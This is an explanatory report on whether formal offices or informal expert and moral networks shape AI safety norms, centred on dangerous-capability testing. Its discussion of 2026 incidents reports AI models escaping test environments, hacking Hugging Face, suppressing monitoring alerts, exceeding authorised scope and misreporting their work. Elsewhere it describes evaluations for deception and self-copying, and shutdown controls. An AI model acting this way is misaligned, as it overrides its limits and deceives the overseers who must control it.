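# Formal offices and informal networks as channels of influence over AI safety norms

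## Offices, networks and norms: what is being compared

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what people who build, sell and regulate AI should do to keep it from causing harm. Some have the force of law, while others rest on published promises, professional habit or colleagues' approval. Regulators, company boards and chief executives shape these norms through the positions they hold. Researchers, donors and members of moral movements also shape them, often without authority over the people who comply. How much each channel contributes is a question about power that can be answered without deciding whether the norms are wise.

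One AI safety norm is that developers should test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking new models for nine such abilities, including hacking, deceiving people, helping someone acquire weapons and copying themselves to other computers. Under this proposal, a developer that got alarming results would delay or stop training, or withhold the model from the public.

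Researchers, funders and company executives could all have influenced whether testing AI models before release became normal practice. Researchers proposed the tests and ran early ones. A team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) is dated 17 March, two months before Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal. The researchers needed funding, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good), lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had to give outsiders access to unreleased models.

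Finally, officials have begun to write related duties into law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains for business readers in *United States*. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill of December 2026, objects that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

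### Four terms

An office is a position with defined powers that belong to the post and pass to the next holder, an idea central to the sociologist Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy. Governors, chief executives and the chairs of standards committees all hold offices. An informal network consists of people linked by acquaintance, collaboration, trust or shared belief, and no rule gives any of them authority over the others. A respected researcher who drops out of a network leaves no post for a successor to fill. Some networks are epistemic communities, whose members share expert knowledge, some are moral communities, whose members share obligations, and many are a mixture of the two.

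The same person can exert influence through either channel. The Shevlane paper had 21 authors from 12 institutions, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company employee who writes a paper with academics from elsewhere is acting through a network. If that employee later signs off a model's release, the approval carries authority because of the office they hold. The comparison is therefore between ways of exerting influence rather than groups of people.

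A norm is a shared expectation about what ought to be done, whether or not a law or contract enforces it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) emphasize the "ought". If every company tested its models only because testing improved sales, testing would be a regular practice but not a norm. They also distinguish between whether a norm exists and whether it is obeyed. When the United States explained why it needed to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines, because without one the United States would have had no need to justify using them.

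Influence is the difference a person or group makes to which norms people propose, adopt or obey, compared with what would have happened without that person or group. Prominence is therefore a poor guide to influence. An official who signs a rule that any successor would also have signed has little influence on it, while an obscure adviser who changed one clause may have had considerable influence.

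Technical norms, which concern how to test, also need to be separated from ethical ones. Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* focuses on a model's ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. One working convention, described in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Asterisk's interview with an evaluator, is to assume that a model that shows any example of such behaviour could repeat it on a larger scale.

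An ethical norm concerns what risk is acceptable, and no experiment can settle that. Shevlane and colleagues illustrated "extreme" harm with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted uses much lower figures. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could seek to block a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The first set of figures marks out a research topic and the second a ground for going to court, but somebody had to choose both, and skill at testing models gives nobody a special right to make that choice. The two sorts of norm also overlap in practice, because a testing method that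 assumes the worst case includes a view about how cautious to be.

### How a norm develops

Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages, each involving different people and motives. They had states in mind and drew their main examples from women's suffrage and the laws of war.

In the first stage, emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong or that a new one is a duty. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped to found what became the Red Cross and promoted the rule that armies should treat the wounded and their medics as neutrals. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and that organisation influences the norm. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs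 and benefits.

The next stage is the norm's spread, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a "norm cascade". It starts once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, and from then on imitation and peer pressure largely replace argument as the reason others follow. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, including countries that faced no domestic pressure. Governments at this stage want to gain legitimacy, to belong and to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely begins before a third of states have adopted the norm, though some states count for more than others. France and Britain made land mines, so their support for a ban mattered more than that of a country without mines.

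At the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted. Professional training helps bring this about. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to put life above all else.

Finnemore and Sikkink think most norms must enter specific rules and organisations before they can spread widely, but suffrage spread first and entered international rules afterwards, so they do not give binding rules a fixed place in this sequence. Because this report compares offices with networks, it makes sense to add a fourth stage, formalisation, in which an office holder makes the norm binding through a statute, regulation, contract or company rule. Formalisation can happen before, during or after the spread.

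The scheme needs some adjustment for AI. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a threshold of one third means little. But the idea of a critical adopter carries over well, because a testing norm fails at its main purpose if a leading developer ignores it. Finnemore and Sikkink also assumed that norm entrepreneurs usually need the support of states, though they mention an exception in environmental politics, where activists pressed McDonald's directly over its clamshell sandwich containers. Testing for dangerous abilities began in a similar way, with researchers and companies.

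The people with the most influence over the testing norm have probably changed from stage to stage. When the norm emerged, the researchers and whoever kept them employed mattered most. Its spread depended more on executives, who could adopt or reject a policy. METR, a non-profit that began as ARC's evaluation team, says that it prototyped a way of scaling safeguards to measured abilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

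Formalisation gives legislators the advantage, though less control over content than one might expect. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a GovAI study of California's law first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a statute that lets companies design their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Companies therefore decide much of the substance of the obligations the state imposes. Anthropic's draft bill extends company influence to the wording of the law, although Congress would still have to pass it. The competing bills before Congress in November 2026 suggest that AI safety norms had not yet been internalised, that is, taken for granted.

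### Why influence is hard to observe

Much of the persuading happens in private. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants of two events in February 2023, an online discussion of their topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. Any participant might have supplied the decisive idea or talked the others out of a worse one, and the author list would not show it. Commercial secrecy also makes influence harder to trace. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated story from October 2026, relied on unnamed people for its account of how companies and evaluators had bargained over what the evaluators could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative in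 assessing how far AI was speeding up its research.

Office holders also sign documents, and the people who sign tend to get the credit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) introduces METR's new access by citing a commitment the company had made a month earlier, with a link to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement the company had signed. The same announcement mentions that METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. The essay may have led to the access, or the year of working together may have helped to produce the essay, and a public statement of this kind is consistent with both. Networks also claim credit, and METR's account of where company policies came from is self-reported.

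A tie between two people who agree does not establish that either convinced the other, because like-minded people seek one another out and funders pick grantees whose concerns they already share. AI risk was already one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas when it recommended the larger of its grants to ARC. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes the money as general support over two years, which is weak evidence that the funder had any say in how ARC tested models. Shevlane and colleagues point out that regulators have long relied on risk assessments of food, drugs, airliners and cars, and somebody else might well have carried the practice over to AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) also recommended assessments of dangerous capabilities as a safety standard, but the dates alone do not show whether this was borrowing or independent convergence.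 Network measures have a related limit, since a map of who works with whom shows only opportunities for influence.

The question can still be investigated, because people who justify norms leave documents that a historian can put in order. The evidence is most convincing when someone changed position after a particular contact, gave reasons at the time, and had something to lose by changing. Wording that passes from an informal draft into a binding rule is also good evidence, at least about who shaped the text. An interested party's own claim to have made the difference is weaker evidence.

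### The bodies involved

A few kinds of organisation recur. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models and write their own safety policies. Government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and a new New York office which, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will oversee large developers under a state law that takes effect in January 2027. Standards bodies turn practices into written specifications. Some are private associations, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio test models or check companies' claims about them. Funders range from specialists in AI risk to general philanthropies. Epoch AI's *Funders* records that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the research group $22.7 million in October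 2026. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) names the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the members of a collective that supported METR. Online forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, let researchers circulate arguments without approval from a journal or an employer; Barnes posted her account of the GPT-4 tests on LessWrong. These categories overlap. METR, for example, belongs to a NIST consortium, receives money from the UK institute and has a technical assistance contract with the European office. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses free computing credits from them.

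### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes research part of AI safety. On the Safety Conception, the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. On the Catastrophic Conception, it is mainly or only about disasters that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which excludes much philosophy and many governance proposals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception, saying that it best explains what the field's standard projects have in common and would do most to reduce harm. There is a practical case for a narrower focus in at least some research. Shevlane and colleagues noted that evaluations for bias and toxicity already existed, while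 very few dealt with harm on the largest scale.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that how AI safety is defined affects who is heard as an expert. The definition may also bias any comparison of offices with networks. New York has laws on companion chatbots and on chatbot safety for minors, which count as AI safety under the broad definition but hardly at all under the catastrophic one. A small research network has been most active on catastrophic risks, so someone who counts only norms about those risks is more likely to conclude that networks matter. The testing norm is one of these, so evidence about its origins does not necessarily apply to AI norms in general.

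### Three views

One view is that holders of formal offices determine AI safety norms, because only they can adopt a norm for an organisation, pay for its enforcement and punish those who ignore it. A rival view is that expert circles and moral communities determine the norms, because they settle what office holders believe to be true, possible and decent before those office holders act. A third view is that the two groups are largely not in competition, because the office holders, the experts and the money all come from one small elite.

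## The case that formal offices decide

The classic account of formal office comes from Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber wanted to explain why large numbers of people follow instructions from someone they have never met and may not admire. He argued that people in modern states and companies do so because they accept certain rules as valid and believe that whoever holds a post under those rules has the right to give orders. He called this legal-rational authority. For AI, it implies that developers will reliably follow a safety norm once someone with the right to give orders has ordered it, and that until then the norm is only advice.

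### Weber on office and authority

An office in Weber's sense has a jurisdiction, the set of decisions that the rules assign to it. Outside that jurisdiction, its holder has no more standing than anyone else. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal from one level to the next. Officials work from written files, so a successor can see what the office has decided and why. Superiors appoint officials for their qualifications, which candidates usually prove through training or an examination. The post is separate from the person, so officials cannot sell it or leave it to their children, and they keep its money and papers apart from their own. Weber saw the same pattern in large private firms, so his account covers chief executives as well as regulators.

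These features give offices staying power. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served a subpoena on OpenAI, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If Bonta left his post, the subpoena would still stand, and even a successor with no interest in AI would inherit the file. (Bonta is an imperfect example, because Californians elect their attorney general and Weber's model official owes the post to a superior.)

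Weber contrasted legal-rational authority with charismatic authority, in which followers obey a person, such as a prophet or war leader, whom they believe to have extraordinary gifts. A charismatic leader needs no jurisdiction or files and can overturn established rules, but the authority lasts only while followers keep believing. To make it outlive the leader, they have to convert it into a more durable form, often a set of offices. A supporter of the office view would say the same of a revered AI researcher, who may persuade a whole generation to worry about a danger, but whose worry will guide companies after the researcher has gone only if somebody has written it into budgets, job descriptions and rules.

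In practice, formal and informal authority mix. A founder who runs a company has both an office and a personal following, and that following can outweigh the board's formal powers. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the claim that a norm matters only if it changes what people do when the change requires them to give something up. When companies compete, they make such changes only if somebody can punish those who refuse, pay for compliance or stop a project. Only office holders can do these things, so they decide which norms matter.

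Developers' sacrifices to follow a norm are evidence that it has force, but they are not the only thing that makes it matter. A developer that praises safety testing but releases every model on schedule, whatever the results, is not following the norm in any useful way. But some norms, especially technical ones, require little sacrifice and still have large effects. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes an OpenAI proposal that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Companies would give up little by agreeing on a measure, yet the choice would determine which models face scrutiny.

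OpenAI's own rules support the claim about competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the company has stated in advance that competition may loosen its standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also says that its pause in training in 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to act without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government interventions that change the incentives. These statements deserve some discount because OpenAI has an interest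 in how its competitors are regulated.

The pause is also evidence against the claim, since OpenAI paused at its own expense without a government order. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and says it decided this independently of any security incident. A defender of the office view can fairly reply that executives must have approved both decisions, but this shifts the argument from sanctions to the right to stop a project, which a company can exercise over its own work.

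The claim that only office holders have the necessary means is the weakest of the three. A rich donor with no office can sustain a line of research or let it end. Staff can resign, customers can leave, and a researcher with no post can publish a finding that badly damages a company. Only office holders, however, can give an order that binds people who disagree with it. A threat to resign makes a decision harder to take, but an order from the responsible office settles the matter unless a higher office reverses it. Even this power depends on people being likely to obey, a condition Weber included in his definition of authority.

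### What governments could compel by December 2026

The European Union has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that supply general-purpose models (those suited to many different tasks). It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

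So far the Commission has mainly obtained answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, the requests asked the largest AI companies what safety measures they had, how they used outside experts to test models and how they monitored models already on the market. The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, but a Commission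 spokesperson would confirm only the requests.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because the incidents began during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. It also reports a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during a test but begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. A court may therefore have to settle the limits of the office's jurisdiction.

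California has gone further in practice. Attorney General Rob Bonta can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but he has relied heavily on older, more general powers. In October 2025 he ended an investigation of about a year and a half into OpenAI's plans to restructure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office says he secured concessions, including that OpenAI would prioritize safety. This is his own office's account of his success, but he did have legal authority over the company because its parent was a charity.

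In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* identifies the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than the AI statute. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. In December 2026 Bonta had a subpoena and a pending case. If he wins, a court will have imposed a safety norm on a leading developer.

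New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. The main duties under New York's law have not yet taken effect, so its oversight office has had little chance to compel anything. California has the best-documented state enforcement. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

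The British and American government institutes have expertise but very little power to compel developers. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, has a statutory right to demand a model for testing, so both depend on agreements with the companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The UK institute can still embarrass a developer. In September it reported that OpenAI's Astra launched unprompted simulated cyberattacks more often than earlier models did.

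The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an odder case because the country's most powerful office holder chose not to impose requirements. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring note that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

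The companies later agreed to deadlines, according to a White House statement of 3 December reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by that date. The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but for now a company that missed the deadlines would break no law. The Accord still has some influence. OpenAI cited its commitments under it when agreeing to admit outside evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

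This record counts against the claim that states already determine AI safety norms. By December 2026 governments had compelled a good deal of disclosure, but none was publicly known to have made a company change how it trains its models. Governments' powers can still influence companies without being used, because companies try to anticipate them. OpenAI's September pause came after California had opened a formal investigation and the AI Office had sent its first requests. That timing is consistent with fear of regulators, alarm at the incidents, or both.

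### Offices inside OpenAI

The clearest exercises of authority in 2026 took place inside companies. On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the settings that control which internet addresses a computer can reach, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account.

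On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also criticised how it reported its work to users. Withholding the model was costly, and an outside researcher might have argued for it but could not have ordered it.

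The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* indicates who had the formal right to make such decisions. For each release that the policy covers, a Safety Advisory Group studies reports on the model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without waiting for their advice; OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The written reports, defined responsibilities and higher level of review are all features that Weber associated with bureaucracy.

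If OpenAI followed this procedure, Altman or his delegate made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But Jain gave the company's public explanation, and it remains unclear who made the decision, what the advisory group recommended and whether the board committee intervened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also leaves the usual process unclear, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

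The rule behind each decision is also uncertain. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Jain complained that the model exceeded its instructions and reported poorly on its work. This behavior could make any of those abilities more dangerous, but it does not by itself show that the model crossed a threshold. The April 2025 version gives even less guidance on halting training. It requires safeguards during development only for models that have reached the highest danger level, "Critical", or that OpenAI expects to reach it.

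On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to codify this practice, so the September pause may have rested more on executive discretion than on a written rule. Discretion is less durable than the authority Weber described, because the next chief executive could use it differently.

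OpenAI has since replaced some of that discretion with formal procedures. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. It had also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command, even if a project's researchers have not built their own shutdown mechanism.

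### Signing what others have drafted

Critics of the office view can object that officials often only ratify rules that other people wrote. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* offers some evidence for this. OpenAI published it to explain how its practices match legal requirements, including California's frontier law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company also acknowledges in it that it drew on METR's idea of scaling safeguards to measured abilities. Legislators gave OpenAI a reason to publish, but some of the content draws on the work of METR, a non-profit that could not have required anything of the company.

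The reply is that office holders choose among competing drafts. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Prominent researchers had supported it. A year later he signed the narrower transparency law now in force, from the same state senator who had introduced SB 1047. A community of experts had a draft, a sponsor and a majority in the legislature, but one office holder's refusal defeated them. The drafters influenced what he eventually signed, but he determined how much of their programme became law.

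Bonta's lawsuit is a different kind of counterexample because it relies on public nuisance law, which AI safety researchers did not create and which an attorney general can invoke before anyone proposes an AI norm. He did depend on others for facts, though. The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

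The ratification objection therefore holds only in some cases. It is strongest when officials have only one serious draft and cannot judge it themselves, and weakest when they have alternatives and are willing to reject a draft.

### Can offices obtain the expertise they lack?

Few legislators or commissioners could design a test for whether a model can hack a power station. If they cannot write technical norms, the people who can may hold the real power. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about international governance in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They believe that no single government or body will be able to govern AI without building coalitions and working closely with experts in industry, universities and civil society. They point out that even the developers understand their models poorly, and that the models keep changing after release.

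Office holders can hire experts or commission their advice. The AI Office has a scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Punto Informatico reports that the office followed the panel's advice when it sent its requests for information. Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics after his veto, and legislators drew on it for the law he signed. Officials can also make companies pay for expertise. Virkkunen describes testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. In each case the office decides what to ask the experts and whether to act on their answer.

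Weber would have accepted much of this reply, since he thought trained knowledge was a main source of bureaucratic power. But he also warned that a politician who heads a ministry is an amateur facing professionals. An official who cannot judge a technical question must choose advisers by reputation, and those reputations come largely from other experts. An office that commissions expert advice still makes the final decision, but it may let a research community set the range of options.

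Weber made an exception for private business, which he thought knew its own field better than the state did because a firm's survival depends on having the facts right. Virkkunen's account fits this in part, since she said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. But she also said that the companies it was dealing with sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which suggests that Weber's exception may be too generous to AI companies.

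The same difficulty would affect OpenAI's proposed capability limits. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Even a regulator that hired the best specialists and wrote such a limit into law would need access to the company's systems to find out whether a model had crossed it.

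## The case that expert circles and moral communities decide

Officials who cannot judge a technical question have to trust someone who can. On the view that networks determine AI safety norms, this trust lets experts settle which dangers officials take seriously and which remedies they consider, long before anyone adopts a rule. Moral communities influence norms through members who change jobs, donate money or resign because they believe they ought to. Enough of these choices can determine which norms win support.

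Expert advice and shared obligation often work through the same people, but either can occur without the other. For example, a minister can accept a scientist's account of a danger without caring about the scientist's values, and a researcher can turn down a job on principle without persuading any official.

### How experts define problems for officials

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a journal issue on epistemic communities, argued that a government's policy on a complex technical matter can depend on how specialists describe the problem. When officials do not know what is causing a problem or what their options would achieve, they turn to people with a reputation for knowing. These specialists explain causes and effects, which helps governments work out their own interests. They may also propose policies and identify the points worth negotiating over. The officials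 still make the decision, but they rely on the specialists' description of the problem. Haas thought that a community's influence lasts best when its members take posts in ministries and international bodies, so his theory conflicts less with the office view than it first appears to.

He gave four criteria for an epistemic community. Its members share values that give them a reason to act. They hold the same beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help. They agree on how to tell good evidence from bad. They also have a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the hope of making people better off. The causal beliefs distinguish such a community from a lobby. If new evidence undermined the belief behind a policy, the community's members should stop advocating the policy, whereas a lobby would look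 for another argument.

The researchers who proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities meet most of these criteria. They wanted to prevent extreme harm, believed that undetected abilities could cause it, and had a policy to offer. They agreed less on evidence, because the tests were new and nobody knew how well a laboratory result predicted harm outside the laboratory.

Officials do not listen to every such group. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applies Haas's framework to AI researchers, lists conditions that make experts more persuasive, including access to top decision-makers in companies and governments and "policy field coherence". This coherence is greater when respected numbers exist, when the issue involves technical systems and when the experts' aims fit the norms that institutions already hold. The paper judged that AI researchers met these conditions and probably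 would for some time. But the need to fit existing norms weakens the claim that experts decide, because if officials listen mainly to experts whose aims they already favor, the officials are partly deciding the outcome themselves.

The theory's best-known applications are to ozone protection and nuclear arms control. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) gave an American epistemic community a key role in arms control. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that later research had mostly studied scientists and single cases. A single success cannot show how often governments ignored similar groups. Haas's theory is therefore better at explaining how experts might determine a norm than at predicting when they will.

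In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane explained how expert circles form without anybody founding them. She studied researchers on the spread of farming innovations and mathematicians working on finite groups. In each field, a few very productive people knew one another and had taught or worked with many of the rest. Newcomers entered the field through them and picked up their sense of which problems deserved attention. Crane took her title from the chemist Robert Boyle's name for his circle in the 1640s, before England had a Royal Society. An invisible college works through contact like the workshop that Shevlane and colleagues thanked in their paper on extreme risks. Nobody there could order anyone to study dangerous abilities, but a young researcher who attended would have learned that respected people thought the subject important.

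Another sociologist, Gil Eyal, thought that research on expertise focused too much on the experts themselves. In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), he distinguished experts, who are people with a recognised claim to perform a task, from expertise, which is all the people, tools, concepts and institutions needed to perform it. He applied this distinction to the steep rise in autism diagnoses in the United States. He traced the rise to the closing of large residential institutions for children with intellectual disabilities, after which parents, therapists and researchers together built new ways of recognising and treating autism. Parents had no professional standing, but they were essential to this expertise because they filled in diagnostic checklists and carried out therapy at home.

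By Eyal's definition, expertise in testing AI models includes skilled testers, sets of test tasks, a great deal of computing power and access to the model before release. Researchers supply the skill and many of the tasks. The company controls access, so its executives can weaken the testers' expertise without discrediting any of the testers. Eyal's account therefore implies that office holders still have some of the power, because they control much of what experts need.

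### Obligation without orders

In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, defined a religion as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites its followers in a single moral community. He considered sacred whatever a group sets apart and protects with prohibitions. Sacred things need not be gods, and Durkheim noted that French revolutionaries had tried to make liberty and reason sacred. Members of a moral community feel bound by its rules but also want to keep them. Someone who breaks a rule risks the disapproval of people whose opinion they value, even if nobody has a right to punish them.

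Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) called people who try to extend such rules to everyone else moral entrepreneurs, a concept similar to Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs. Becker's typical crusader, such as an American campaigner for the prohibition of alcohol, sees an evil and is not satisfied until a rule forbids it. Crusaders care more about ends than wording, so they often leave the drafting to professionals. Psychiatrists, for example, wrote their profession's ideas into American laws on sexual offenders. A successful crusade usually leaves behind an agency to enforce the rule, and its staff may care more about keeping their jobs and winning respect than about the evil. On Becker's account, moral entrepreneurs can start a norm, but they tend to lose control of it, first to experts and then to officials.

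### Effective altruism and rationalism

Effective altruists trace their movement to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that you should save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer concluded that people should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to an Agence France-Presse profile in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, two financial professionals launched GiveWell in 2007 to analyse how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, lists its main causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI falls under the last, which gained support as many members adopted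 longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a central moral priority.

Rationalism is a movement that shares many members and ideas with effective altruism. Rationalists try to reason from evidence and probabilities, and their main forum is LessWrong. The Standard traces the movement to an online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.

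*AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the effective altruist and rationalist communities reward rigour, moral scrupulosity and solitary technical brilliance more than building organisations. According to the post, rationalists prize "wizard power", such as making an original research contribution, over "king power", such as raising and directing an army of researchers. Wizard power closely resembles the influence of an informal network, and king power resembles that of a formal office. If the post is right, these communities' values steer talented people away from positions in which they could give orders.

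Obligation most obviously affects people's choice of career. In *Building the field of AI safety*, 80,000 Hours, a careers service close to the movement, recommends "fieldbuilding", which means developing talent and infrastructure for other people's safety work. It argues that an hour of good fieldbuilding can make many hours of direct work possible, and that too few people do it. An employer would have to offer a salary to fill such a role, but the careers service relies on an argument that works only on readers who already feel they ought to use their working lives to do as much good as they can.

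The tithe-like pledge directs money in the same way. Resignation is a bigger sacrifice for the member and attracts more attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The Standard reports that his post drew more than 100 million views and that Dario Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down a few days later. The timing suggests that Coxon may have had some influence on Amodei, who says he is not an effective altruist. But OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei had plenty of other reasons to write.

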